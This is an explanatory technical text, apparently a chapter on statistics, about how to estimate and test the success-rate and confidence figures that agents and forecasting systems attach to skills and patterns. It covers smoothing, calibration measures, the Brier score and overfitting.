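When choosing practice tasks, RATs estimates the robot's competence at a skill using the lower end of the Wilson interval, so that one lucky success doesn't make the skill look reliable. The robot favours tasks of middling difficulty, scoring them with 4r(1 − r), where r is its estimated competence. The score peaks when r is 0.5. The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses, a raw rate of 0.42 with a lower bound of 0.19. The lower bound gives a score of 0.62, while the raw rate would have given 0.97. Lifting a tissue box still ranked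 above the other candidates, and the robot then failed at it four times.

These counts are also a crude measure of each skill's contribution, because when a run succeeds, RATs updates the record of every learned skill the run used. A weak skill's recorded success rate can therefore rise when it is used alongside strong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the library as a whole is useful. On one set of simulated tasks, RATs succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for an agent without its learned skills or its team of planning and checking agents. This comparison doesn't show whether a skill with a stored success rate of 42% later succeeds 42% of the time.

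### Does smoothing help? The case of Bayesian-Agent

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, compare smoothing with the raw frequency both mathematically and in experiments. The mathematics starts from a skill with a fixed but unknown chance of success, θ. Over many possible samples of n uses, each rule has an average squared error:

$$\text{raw: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n} \qquad \text{Laplace: } \frac{n\theta(1-\theta) + (1-2\theta)^2}{(n+2)^2}$$

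The raw frequency is right on average, and all its error comes from chance variation. Laplace smoothing reduces that variation by dividing by n + 2 instead of n, but adds a bias towards one half, which is the (1 − 2θ)² term. Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), the comparison simplifies, and smoothing does at least as well when

$$\theta(1-\theta) \geq \frac{n}{8n+4}$$

For five uses the right-hand side is 5/44, and the condition holds for any θ between about 0.13 and 0.87. For one use the range is 0.09 to 0.91, and for very large n it narrows towards 0.15 to 0.85. By then the choice hardly matters:

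| True rate | Uses | Squared error, raw | Squared error, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |

The exception matters because patterns that come true 95% of the time are the most worth acting on without asking. After five cases, Laplace smoothing gives such a pattern an average figure of 0.82. An assistant would ask its user unnecessary questions for a while, which usually does less harm than trusting a bad pattern. A prior closer to the true rate would reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues also prove that the Beta mean has the lowest expected squared error for anyone who accepts the prior, but this doesn't help someone whose prior is wrong.

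Bayesian-Agent maintains written skills for a language model. It stores the Beta mean for auditing, but uses a more elaborate score to choose what to show the model. That score combines the smoothed success rate with smoothed counts of features such as the type of failure, the running time and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The score treats these features as independent once the outcome is known. The proof therefore supports smoothing in general but doesn't cover the exact score used in the experiments.

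Bayesian-Agent uses fixed thresholds to act on the record. It retires a skill after at least three failures if its smoothed rate is below 0.45, and adds a correction when the same type of failure has occurred twice. If no earlier rule applies, it condenses a skill's text after three or more uses with a smoothed rate of at least 0.72. Records of 4 out of 5 and 400 out of 500 would both pass that last threshold on raw frequency, but only the second passes after smoothing, because the first narrowly misses at 0.714.

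The main experiment used 40 financial reasoning tasks. For comparison, a second version of the system replaced the smoothed score with the raw success rate. Both versions started without any record and learned as they went along. The researchers ran them with two DeepSeek models, called flash and pro, inside two *harnesses*, the programs that run a model's tools and pass it the results. These are the numbers of tasks solved, alongside runs without any skill updating:

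| Harness and model | No updating | Raw rate | Bayesian-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent, flash | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent, pro | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| Bayesian-Agent's own, flash | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Bayesian-Agent's own, pro | 26 | 18 | 28 |

In GenericAgent, the two versions tied with one model and differed by three tasks with the other, which could easily be chance. In Bayesian-Agent's own harness, the gaps were 13 and 10 tasks, mostly because the raw-rate version solved 10 and 8 fewer tasks than the agent without any updating. Bayesian-Agent solved only 3 and 2 more than that agent.

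Many of the raw-rate runs produced no valid output, so there was no calculation to grade. Some never created the requested file, and others crashed on blank rows in the market data. Bayesian-Agent kept instructions in its prompt to create the file, skip blank rows and check the format, and it used about two and a half times as many tokens. The raw rate seems to have caused failures by affecting which instructions the agent saw, and the result doesn't show that smoothed figures are closer to the truth.

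In a rerun with the tasks in a different order, the flash model solved 27 instead of 28, and the raw-rate version again solved 15. The counts don't depend on order, but an early failure can change the instructions for later tasks and therefore their outcomes.

In another mode, Bayesian-Agent learns from a finished run and retries only the failed tasks. In GenericAgent with the flash model, this raised the share of these financial tasks solved from 45% to 65%, and raised scores on two other benchmarks from 80% to 95% and from 90% to 100%. A retry can't lower the score because the system keeps its earlier successes, and the experiments compare the result with the first run rather than with a plain second attempt. They count completed tasks and don't compare a skill's stored reliability with its later success rate.

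### XCS: right on average but inaccurate

*Learning classifier systems*, an older family of programs, store the error of each prediction as well as the prediction itself. They keep a population of if-then rules, score them by experience and breed new rules from the best ones. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), the first of them, Holland and Reitman's CS-1 of 1978, already gave each rule a predicted payoff and a record of how often the program had used it. Holland's revised design of 1980 replaced these with one number, "strength", the credit that a rule had accumulated. A rule that receives a payoff of 1000 half the time and nothing otherwise can look as strong as one that receives 500 every time, although only the second rule's payoff is predictable.

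Stewart Wilson's XCS, from 1995, went back to predictions and based each rule's fitness for breeding on how accurate its prediction is. Butz (2005), in *The XCS Learning Classifier System*, sets out the updates. When a rule has predicted a payoff R and the program receives P,

$$R \leftarrow R + \beta(P - R) \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta(|P - R| - \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the rule's average error and β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The program then converts the error into an accuracy κ:

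$$\kappa = \begin{cases} 1 & \varepsilon \leq \varepsilon_0 \\ \alpha\,(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^{-\eta} & \varepsilon > \varepsilon_0 \end{cases}$$

The constant ε₀ is the error the designer will tolerate, and α and η set how steeply accuracy falls beyond it. A rule's fitness moves towards its share of the total accuracy of the rules that recommended the same action in that situation.

Suppose a rule earns 1000 when it is right, which happens in 70% of cases, and nothing otherwise. Its prediction settles around 700, which is correct on average. But each single payoff is either 300 above the prediction or 700 below it, so the mean absolute error is

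$$0.7 \times 300 + 0.3 \times 700 = 420$$

With a tolerated error of 10, α = 0.1 and η = 5, the rule's accuracy is less than one in a billion. Drugowitsch, Loiacono and colleagues confirm that XCS has always estimated error as a mean absolute difference and propose a new definition for a later version.

A 70% rule can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still count as inaccurate in XCS. A rule that is always wrong, however, counts as fully accurate, because it predicts a payoff of 0 and has an error of 0. Half the rules in Butz's ideal solution to one test problem are of this kind, and the program can rely on them to identify actions to avoid.

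The error has a simple relation to the Brier score. If a rule's prediction matches its hit rate p, its error as a share of the full payoff is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice its Brier score. With a payoff of 1000 for each quick answer, the three ways of forecasting Ana would have these average errors:

| What the assistant stores | Brier score | XCS error |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for every message | 0.1716 | 343 |
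| Morning and afternoon | 0.1712 | 342 |
| Free and in a meeting | 0.1380 | 276 |

As with the Brier scores, the three differ only in resolution. This suits XCS, which is meant to find better conditions. A large error may mean that a rule covers situations that need separate rules, as "before noon" covers both Ana's meetings and her free time.

Mean absolute error would be a poor basis for choosing the prediction itself. Predicting 1000 every time would reduce the 70% rule's error from 420 to 300, so a program that minimised this error would overstate the rule's average payoff. XCS avoids the problem because its prediction follows the average payoff.

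If the remaining variation is chance, no better condition exists, and every rule stays inaccurate. Bull notes that an earlier, simpler system of Wilson's, which scores rules by strength, has outperformed XCS on some noisy problems. People's behaviour is often noisy in this way. Even if the system had Ana's calendar, predictions of her replies during free time would still have an error of 180.

Because the learning rate is constant, the prediction also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. With β = 0.2, a single failure moves it from 700 to 560, whether the rule has been tested on ten cases or ten thousand. This helps when behaviour changes, but the prediction never settles as a proportion computed from counts would. The error doesn't measure the amount of evidence either, since 420 describes how much the payoffs vary, not how precisely their average has been estimated.

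### Rules that only look like counting

The memory system Atlas uses a similar update with unequal steps. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, give each new fact a confidence c of 0.5 and change it as evidence arrives:

$$\text{support: } c \leftarrow 1 - 0.3(1 - c) \qquad \text{contradiction: } c \leftarrow 0.7c$$

Each supporting event moves the figure 70% of the way to 1, while each contradiction moves it 30% of the way to 0. A new fact starts at 0.5, so one supporting event raises its figure to 0.85 and a second raises it to 0.955.

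The long-run average follows in three steps, if each event independently supports the pattern with probability p:

1. If the average before an event is m, the average afterwards is p(0.7 + 0.3m) + (1 − p)(0.7m).
2. This simplifies to 0.7p + 0.7m − 0.4pm.
3. In the long run the average stops changing, so the expression must equal m, which gives

$$m = \frac{0.7p}{0.3 + 0.4p}$$

| Share of events that support the pattern | Long-run average of the stored figure |
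|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.98 |

The figure for a pattern that events support half the time averages 0.70. The odds corresponding to the average are 7/3 times the odds of support, because the upward step is 7/3 times the downward one. If both steps were 30%, the update would be the same as XCS's with β = 0.3, and the long-run average would equal p, the probability of support.

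The order of events also affects the figure. With four supporting events and one contradiction, the figure ends at 0.70 if the contradiction comes last and 0.99 if it comes first, though both records are 4 out of 5. More evidence doesn't fix this, because the last few events always affect the figure most. Readers can't work out either the hit rate or the amount of evidence from the figure.

This is a fault only if someone reads the number as a hit rate. Atlas uses it as a filter, so that facts at 0.85 or above can go into an agent's instructions. These facts are mostly advice, such as telling the agent to extract only the name of the jurisdiction from a contract and stop before the clause about where to hold court proceedings. For advice like that, the system may only need to record that recent experience has supported it. Rewriting the instructions with these facts raised GPT-4o's score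 for extracting contract clauses from 61.9% to 70.5%, on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus text.

The filter is lenient, though. A new fact needs only one supporting event to reach 0.85. In the long run, a fact that events contradict as often as they support would be at or above the cutoff a little over a third of the time. The improvement in contract work shows that the selected advice was useful as a whole, but not that facts marked 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

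Written out, the confidence formula in *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* is

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma\left(a \cdot z + b \cdot \log\frac{n}{n_{\min}} + c \cdot |\text{effect}|\right)$$

Here z measures how far a result stands out from chance, n is the sample size, n_min is the smallest sample the platform accepts, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The plan is to fit the coefficients a, b and c to human annotations once the platform has been in use long enough to collect some.

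Until then, the formula can give almost any answer. For Ana's noon pattern, z is about 0.69, n is 200 and the effect is 0.04. If the minimum sample is 50 and all three coefficients are 1, the confidence is 0.89. Lowering b to 0.1 reduces it to 0.70. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the data give no reason to think the time of day matters. Because the formula has no constant term, with positive coefficients it can't give less than 0.5 to any positive association in a large enough sample.

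The platform is meant to show users a confidence label of High, Medium or Low instead of the number. In its worked example, which uses simulated data, 58% of users who import data become customers, compared with 3% of those who don't, and this finding is already labelled "High". Fitted coefficients would give such labels a basis, but the confidence would then estimate how likely annotators are to accept the finding, while the hit rate in the example would still be 58%.

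## How to test a stated figure against held-out outcomes

To test an 80% figure stored with one pattern, a tester counts how often that pattern's prediction comes true in fresh cases. To test whether a system's 80% figures are accurate overall, the tester pools predictions from many patterns and checks their calibration. Pooling needs only a few cases from each pattern, but it can't confirm any single figure. If an assistant marks two patterns 80% and their true hit rates are 95% and 65%, the pooled hit rate can be exactly 80% even though both figures are wrong by 15 points.

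Both tests need held-out outcomes, which lose value as evidence each time someone uses them to adjust the figures.

### One pattern: counting fresh cases

The usual method is the *binomial test*. If a pattern's true hit rate is p₀ and the n fresh cases are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p_0^{\,k}\,(1-p_0)^{n-k}$$

The tester adds up the probabilities of all counts that are at least as far from the expected count as the observed count is. If the total is below 5%, the tester rejects the figure.

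Suppose Ana had answered only 65 of her 100 later morning messages within the hour. If her true rate were 80%, a count that low would occur in about one in 3,000 samples, so the figure would almost certainly be wrong for those months. Her actual count of 80 matches the claim exactly, but it is also consistent with any true rate between about 71% and 87%, so passing the test doesn't establish that the rate is 80%.

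With few cases, the test rarely rejects a stated figure. With 12 fresh cases, it rejects a claimed 80% only if the prediction came true six times or fewer. Even 12 successes out of 12 would not be unlikely enough to reject the claim, because a pattern that holds 80% of the time produces that result 7% of the time.

To find out how many cases are enough, the tester chooses the smallest error worth detecting. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook for engineers, gives the formula for checking a proportion such as the share of defective products:

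$$n \geq \left(\frac{a\,s_0 + b\,s_1}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \qquad \text{where } s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} \text{ and } s_1 = \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$$

Here p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ is the true rate that the tester wants to be able to tell apart from it. The constant a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The constant b is 0.842 for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of rejecting the claim when the true rate is p₁. For a claimed 80% and a true 70%, the formula gives

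$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.458}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 137$$

The same calculation for other true rates shows how quickly the requirement grows as the error gets smaller:

| True hit rate behind a claimed 80% | Chance that 12 cases expose the error | Cases needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 528 |
| 70% | 12% | 137 |
| 60% | 33% | 36 |
| 50% | 61% | 17 |

The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, and a common correction for this adds 10 cases to the 137. A tester who cares only whether the figure is too high can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 109 cases.

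Ana receives about 33 morning messages a month, so 137 would take four months to arrive. Many patterns never collect that many cases. A dozen cases are too few to tell whether 80% or 70% is the better figure, and a pattern that is right half the time still has a 39% chance of passing. A system can use a record that short to catch gross errors, but to catch smaller ones it has to wait for more cases or rely on what the pooled test shows about how it sets its figures.

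### Many patterns: the reliability diagram

Suppose an assistant makes 100 predictions from its various patterns. It gives 50 of them a probability of 0.9, and 35 come true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.6, and 30 come true. A *reliability diagram* compares the stated probabilities with these results:

1. List every prediction with the figure stated in advance and the outcome.
2. Group the predictions by stated figure.
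3. Work out the share that came true in each group, here 70% and 60%.
4. Plot a point for each group, with the stated figure on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. The points are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6).
5. Draw the diagonal where the two are equal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.
6. Mark how far each point could stray from the diagonal by chance.

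The 0.6 point is on the diagonal, but the 0.9 point is far below it. If 0.9 were right, between 41 and 48 of those 50 predictions would come true in about 94% of samples, so chance is very unlikely to explain the observed 35. This assistant is overconfident in the predictions it is most likely to act on without asking.

Grouping is easy when a system uses only a few figures. Many forecasting programs produce values such as 0.713 that may never occur twice, so the tester has to sort them into ranges, or *bins*. The choice of bins can change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, for the summer of 2016. There were only 86 forecasts, and dividing the scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced very different diagrams.

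Dimitriadis and colleagues' remedy is to choose the bins from the data, on the assumption that a higher stated figure should never go with a lower observed frequency. Their procedure, called *isotonic regression*, sorts the predictions by stated figure and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated figure rises. If predictions at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, it merges the second and third into a group with a frequency of one half and leaves the others alone. For the European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey, it put all those between about 17% and 38% in one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time. Dimitriadis and colleagues also add *consistency bands*, the ranges within which the points should fall if the forecasts are calibrated. To calculate these, they assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order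 doesn't matter.

### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{o}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

For each bin b, n is the number of predictions, p̄ is the average stated figure and ō is the share that came true. For the 100 predictions above,

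$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.7 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10$$

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 40 of the 0.6 predictions had come true instead of 30. The assistant would be 20 points too high in one group and 20 points too low in the other, and its ECE would be 0.20. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average stated figure and the observed share would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) proves a version of this for forecasts of continuous quantities, showing that binning can lower the underlying error but never raise it.

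Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because they make chance variation look like miscalibration. If 100 figures all lie close to 70% and are all correct, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.04 with a single bin, about 0.11 with ten bins of ten, and 0.42 with every prediction in its own bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that a squared version of binned ECE always has some bias of this kind, which is negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

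Language models complicate binning because the figures they state tend to cluster on a few values, such as 95 and 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, shows a relative difference of up to about 13% between 10 bins and 20. If a system uses only a few figures, the tester can avoid this problem by grouping by exact figure instead. An ECE published without its binning method can't be compared with others.

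ECE remains popular partly because it is relevant to decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the stated figure passes a threshold, with losses that run from 0 to 1. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that reinterpreting the figures, for instance by treating every 0.9 as a 0.7, could reduce this person's average loss by at most the ECE. But they also show that nobody can estimate ECE reliably from a finite sample when the figures vary continuously. They propose *Cutoff Calibration Error* instead, which compares the expected number of successes with the actual number in every range of stated figures and takes the largest difference as a share of all predictions. For the 100 predictions it is also 0.10, because the 0.9 group should have had 45 successes and had 35. It can be estimated from data, and it still limits the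 possible gain from any reinterpretation that keeps the figures in the same order.

### Splitting the Brier score

Neither measure shows whether the figures are useful. The Brier score for the 100 predictions is

$$\frac{35 \times 0.1^2 + 15 \times 0.9^2 + 30 \times 0.4^2 + 20 \times 0.6^2}{100} = 0.245$$

In all, 65 of the 100 predictions came true. An assistant that had stated 0.65 every time would have scored 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, which is better.

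Murphy's decomposition of 1973 explains why. It splits the score into three parts, where ō without a subscript is the overall share that came true:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{o}_b - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Higher resolution lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of someone who always states the overall rate.

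| | 0.9 and 0.6 | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2450 | 0.2275 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast beats the constant only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Here the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is eight times the resolution gained by splitting the cases into two groups. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would remove the reliability term and reduce the score to 0.225, slightly better than the constant.

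That small advantage may not last. If the two groups had the same true hit rate, chance differences between them would still produce an average resolution of about 0.0023, close to the observed 0.0025. The 100 predictions do show that 0.9 was too high, but they are too few to tell which way of forecasting is better, since even the constant's lead of 0.0175 is only about one standard error.

Murphy's formula is exact only when every prediction in a bin has the same stated figure. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing three scores: the original forecasts' score, their score after recalibration, and the score of a constant forecast. The first minus the second measures miscalibration, and the third minus the second measures how well the forecasts separate the cases. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that a similar split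 exists for a whole family of scores that includes Brier's.

Looking at only one component can lead to bad choices. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that replaces every probability in a bin with the bin's observed frequency. Gupta and Ramdas had ranked it first in an earlier comparison based on calibration error alone. Resin's averages for seven models, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, are these (scores multiplied by 100):

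| | Before | After that method | After smoothed isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| Discrimination (resolution) | 8.282 | 7.177 | 8.283 |
| Brier score | 0.781 | 1.832 | 0.764 |
| Photographs classified correctly | 95.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% |

The method cut miscalibration by more than 80% but more than doubled the Brier score. Smoothed isotonic regression removed less miscalibration but kept the information in the original figures.

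### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

The single 78% for all of Ana's messages was calibrated but useless. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, illustrate the same problem with outcomes that alternate between 0 and 1:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 … | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 … | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 … | No | 0.01 |

The third forecaster plainly knows more than the first, yet only the first is calibrated.

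The constant forecaster has to know the base rate to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. In their game, a forecaster states a probability of rain each day and an opponent, whom later writers call the rainmaker, chooses the weather. The forecaster knows nothing about the rainmaker's plans but sees each day's weather afterwards.

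If the forecaster follows a fixed rule without randomising, the rainmaker, who knows the rule, can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The calibration error is then at least 50 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits this result to Oakes and a different proof of it to Dawid.

The forecaster can escape by choosing each forecast partly at random, as long as the rainmaker can't see the day's random draw before choosing the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows for a target error of 10 points:

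1. Allow only ten forecasts: 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%.
2. Imagine that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day the forecaster can work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding costs at most 5 points.
3. Over 1,000 days, the frequency of rain after each forecast will differ somewhat from the average probability. The expected cost of this chance variation is also at most 5 points on average. With N allowed forecasts and T days, the bound is ½√(N/T).
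4. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply with an expected calibration error of at most 10 points.
5. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to finite games in which both sides may randomise. It implies that if a good reply exists to each strategy, then a single strategy exists that does equally well against all of them.
6. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing what the rainmaker is doing.

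The fifth step is surprising because this kind of reasoning usually fails. As Hart notes, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first report. Hart's proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed usable ones. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, and mathematicians have since improved on that rate. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines how much further it can be improved.

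The theorem applies to forecasters that see outcomes and keep changing their figures. It doesn't apply to an 80% that stays unchanged beside Ana's name, which can easily turn out to be miscalibrated. But a system could become well calibrated by continually revising its figures as outcomes come in, without learning anything about her.

Stricter calibration tests don't solve the problem. A tester might check calibration separately on even days, or on days after rain, but Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass any countable list of such checks. Sandroni also proved a more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of periods. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very likely pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably, whatever the outcomes.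 However, the ignorant forecaster's strategy may be impossibly slow to compute. Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, for which no efficient method is known on ordinary computers.

### Measures that reward the wrong figures

A calibration measure can give forecasters a reason to misstate their figures. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. ECE falls far short of this. Suppose the true probabilities for a large group of people are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states 0.5 for everyone gets an ECE close to zero, while one who states each person's true probability gets at least one third, because almost every figure is unique and is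 therefore compared with only one person's outcome.

Wider bins don't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all the figures with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the example with 100 predictions, an assistant that stated 0.75 throughout would have the same ECE of 0.10 as the one that stated 0.9 and 0.6.

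Their alternative draws a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and splits the predictions into two bins, those below it and those above. For each bin, it squares the difference between the sum of the stated figures and the number of successes. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of predictions, and averages over all possible cut-offs. Leaving out the usual division by the size of each bin makes the measure truthful, because a forecaster can no longer gain by moving predictions from one bin to another. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the forecaster states all the figures before seeing any results.

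When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also cheat by misstating later probabilities to offset earlier errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that begins with fair coin flips, continues with events that certainly won't happen, and ends with events that certainly will. Suppose each part has 100 events and 54 of the flips come up heads. An honest forecaster states 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has an ECE of about 0.013 because of the four extra heads. A dishonest one also states 0.5 for eight of the impossible events. The 0.5 group then contains 54 successes in 108 predictions, and the ECE falls to zero. The Brier score gets worse, however, because each of the eight false statements adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors.

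Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for this sequential setting can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. But their own measure comes very close, by subtracting an allowance for chance variation from an existing calibration measure and adding a small amount of squared error. The possible gain from lying then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of predictions grows.

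A measure built from truthful scores may not be truthful itself. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-Calibration, which takes the worst result over all such scores. A forecaster can sometimes do much better on U-Calibration by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

### What a tester can still rely on

A score is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other figure gives a higher one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic penalty is −ln p when the prediction comes true and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. For the 100 predictions it gives 0.719, against 0.647 for always stating 0.65, so both scores favour always stating 0.65. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty much more heavily, and a single failed prediction stated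 at 100% makes the total infinite. Counting how often the figure is on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

A proper score alone doesn't show how good a forecaster is. The forecasts for Ana's mornings had a Brier score of 0.16, but the tester can't tell whether a better-informed assistant could have scored 0.10, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable Ana is, which the tester doesn't know. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend using proper scores to compare forecasters rather than to judge one alone.

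The simplest comparison is with the base rate. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a Brier score equal to uncertainty minus resolution, so it can't do worse than a constant set at the overall rate. Matching that constant takes no knowledge of individual cases, so only a lower score is evidence of such knowledge. A fair baseline should come from earlier outcomes, because nobody knew in advance that 65 of the 100 predictions would come true. This makes little difference here, because any constant between 52% and 78% would have beaten the assistant's 0.245. For language models, *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) proposes scoring confidence by how much it helps someone decide when to trust an answer.

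Testers can also check calibration within subgroups. If they split Ana's messages by her calendar, the assistant that stored 78% for all of them fails the check, because no single figure can match both her 90% rate when free and her 50% rate in meetings. The theorem about passing any list of checks doesn't apply to this assistant, because its figure stays fixed as outcomes come in.

Testing within subgroups can also expose subtler failures. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. One method gave every answer to a question the same confidence, regardless of content. It had a perfect ECE and a respectable Brier score of 0.17, but could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. An assistant that knew how prompt each contact was, but not when they were busy, would have the same weakness.

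*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration depends on both the figures and the cases used to test them. The same forecaster can pass on one set of cases and fail on another. Testers should therefore define subgroups by facts available before the outcome. If they look only at the messages that Ana answered late, every figure above zero will seem too high. Each subgroup also needs enough cases. Ana's 60 messages during meetings are plenty to reveal a 28-point gap, but reliably detecting a 10-point shortfall from 78% would take nearly 150 messages in that subgroup.

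## Why the figure found with the pattern is usually too high

Ana's 80% held up on later messages, but a figure computed from the same cases in which someone found the pattern is usually lower on new cases. Two things make the original figure too high even when the counting is correct. Anyone who words a pattern to fit a set of cases also fits it to coincidences in those cases, and anyone who keeps the best of many patterns tends to keep one that did well partly by luck.

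### Fitting a pattern to its own cases

Suppose a new client, Ben, has a 50% chance of answering any message within an hour. The assistant looks at five messages to Ben and stores the more common outcome, quick or slow, as the pattern, with its share of the five as the figure. That figure can't be below 60% and averages 69%, although the prediction will be right only half the time. With 20 messages the average figure is 59%, and with 100 it is 54%.

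Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, calls the share of mistakes a rule makes on its own data the *apparent error rate*. Its *optimism* is the amount by which the true error rate, the expected share of mistakes on new outcomes, exceeds the apparent one. For yes-or-no predictions, the average optimism is

$$\omega = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

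Here y is an outcome, ŷ is the rule's prediction for the same case, and the covariance measures how strongly the outcome affects the prediction made for it. In Ben's case the covariance is positive because one quick answer makes "quick" more likely to be the majority, and it is 0.094 for each of his five messages. Doubling that gives 0.19, which is the gap between 69% and 50%.

Efron's example is a football kicker's record of 100 attempts at goal. A rule that used two fitted numbers to predict success from distance mispredicted 31 of them, and the estimated optimism was only 1.2 percentage points. When Efron fitted the same rule to 20 of the kicks, it mispredicted 8, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

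The gap can be much larger when a rule uses more information than the data can support. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, simulated rules that sort cases into two groups. Only one measurement per case was informative, and the rest were noise. These are averages over 1,000 trials:

| Measurements per case | Cases | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
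| 2 | 14 | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 20 | 72% | 66% |
| 5 | 14 | 93% | 75% |
| 5 | 20 | 90% | 78% |

### Estimating the optimism without new cases

*Cross-validation* leaves out one case, fits the rule to the rest, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case. No outcome then affects its own prediction. The *bootstrap* imitates the whole process of collecting data and fitting a rule:

1. Draw a new sample of n cases at random from the original n, allowing repeats.
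2. Fit the rule to this sample.
3. Subtract its error rate on the sample from its error rate on the original cases.
4. Repeat, perhaps 200 times, and add the average difference to the apparent error rate.

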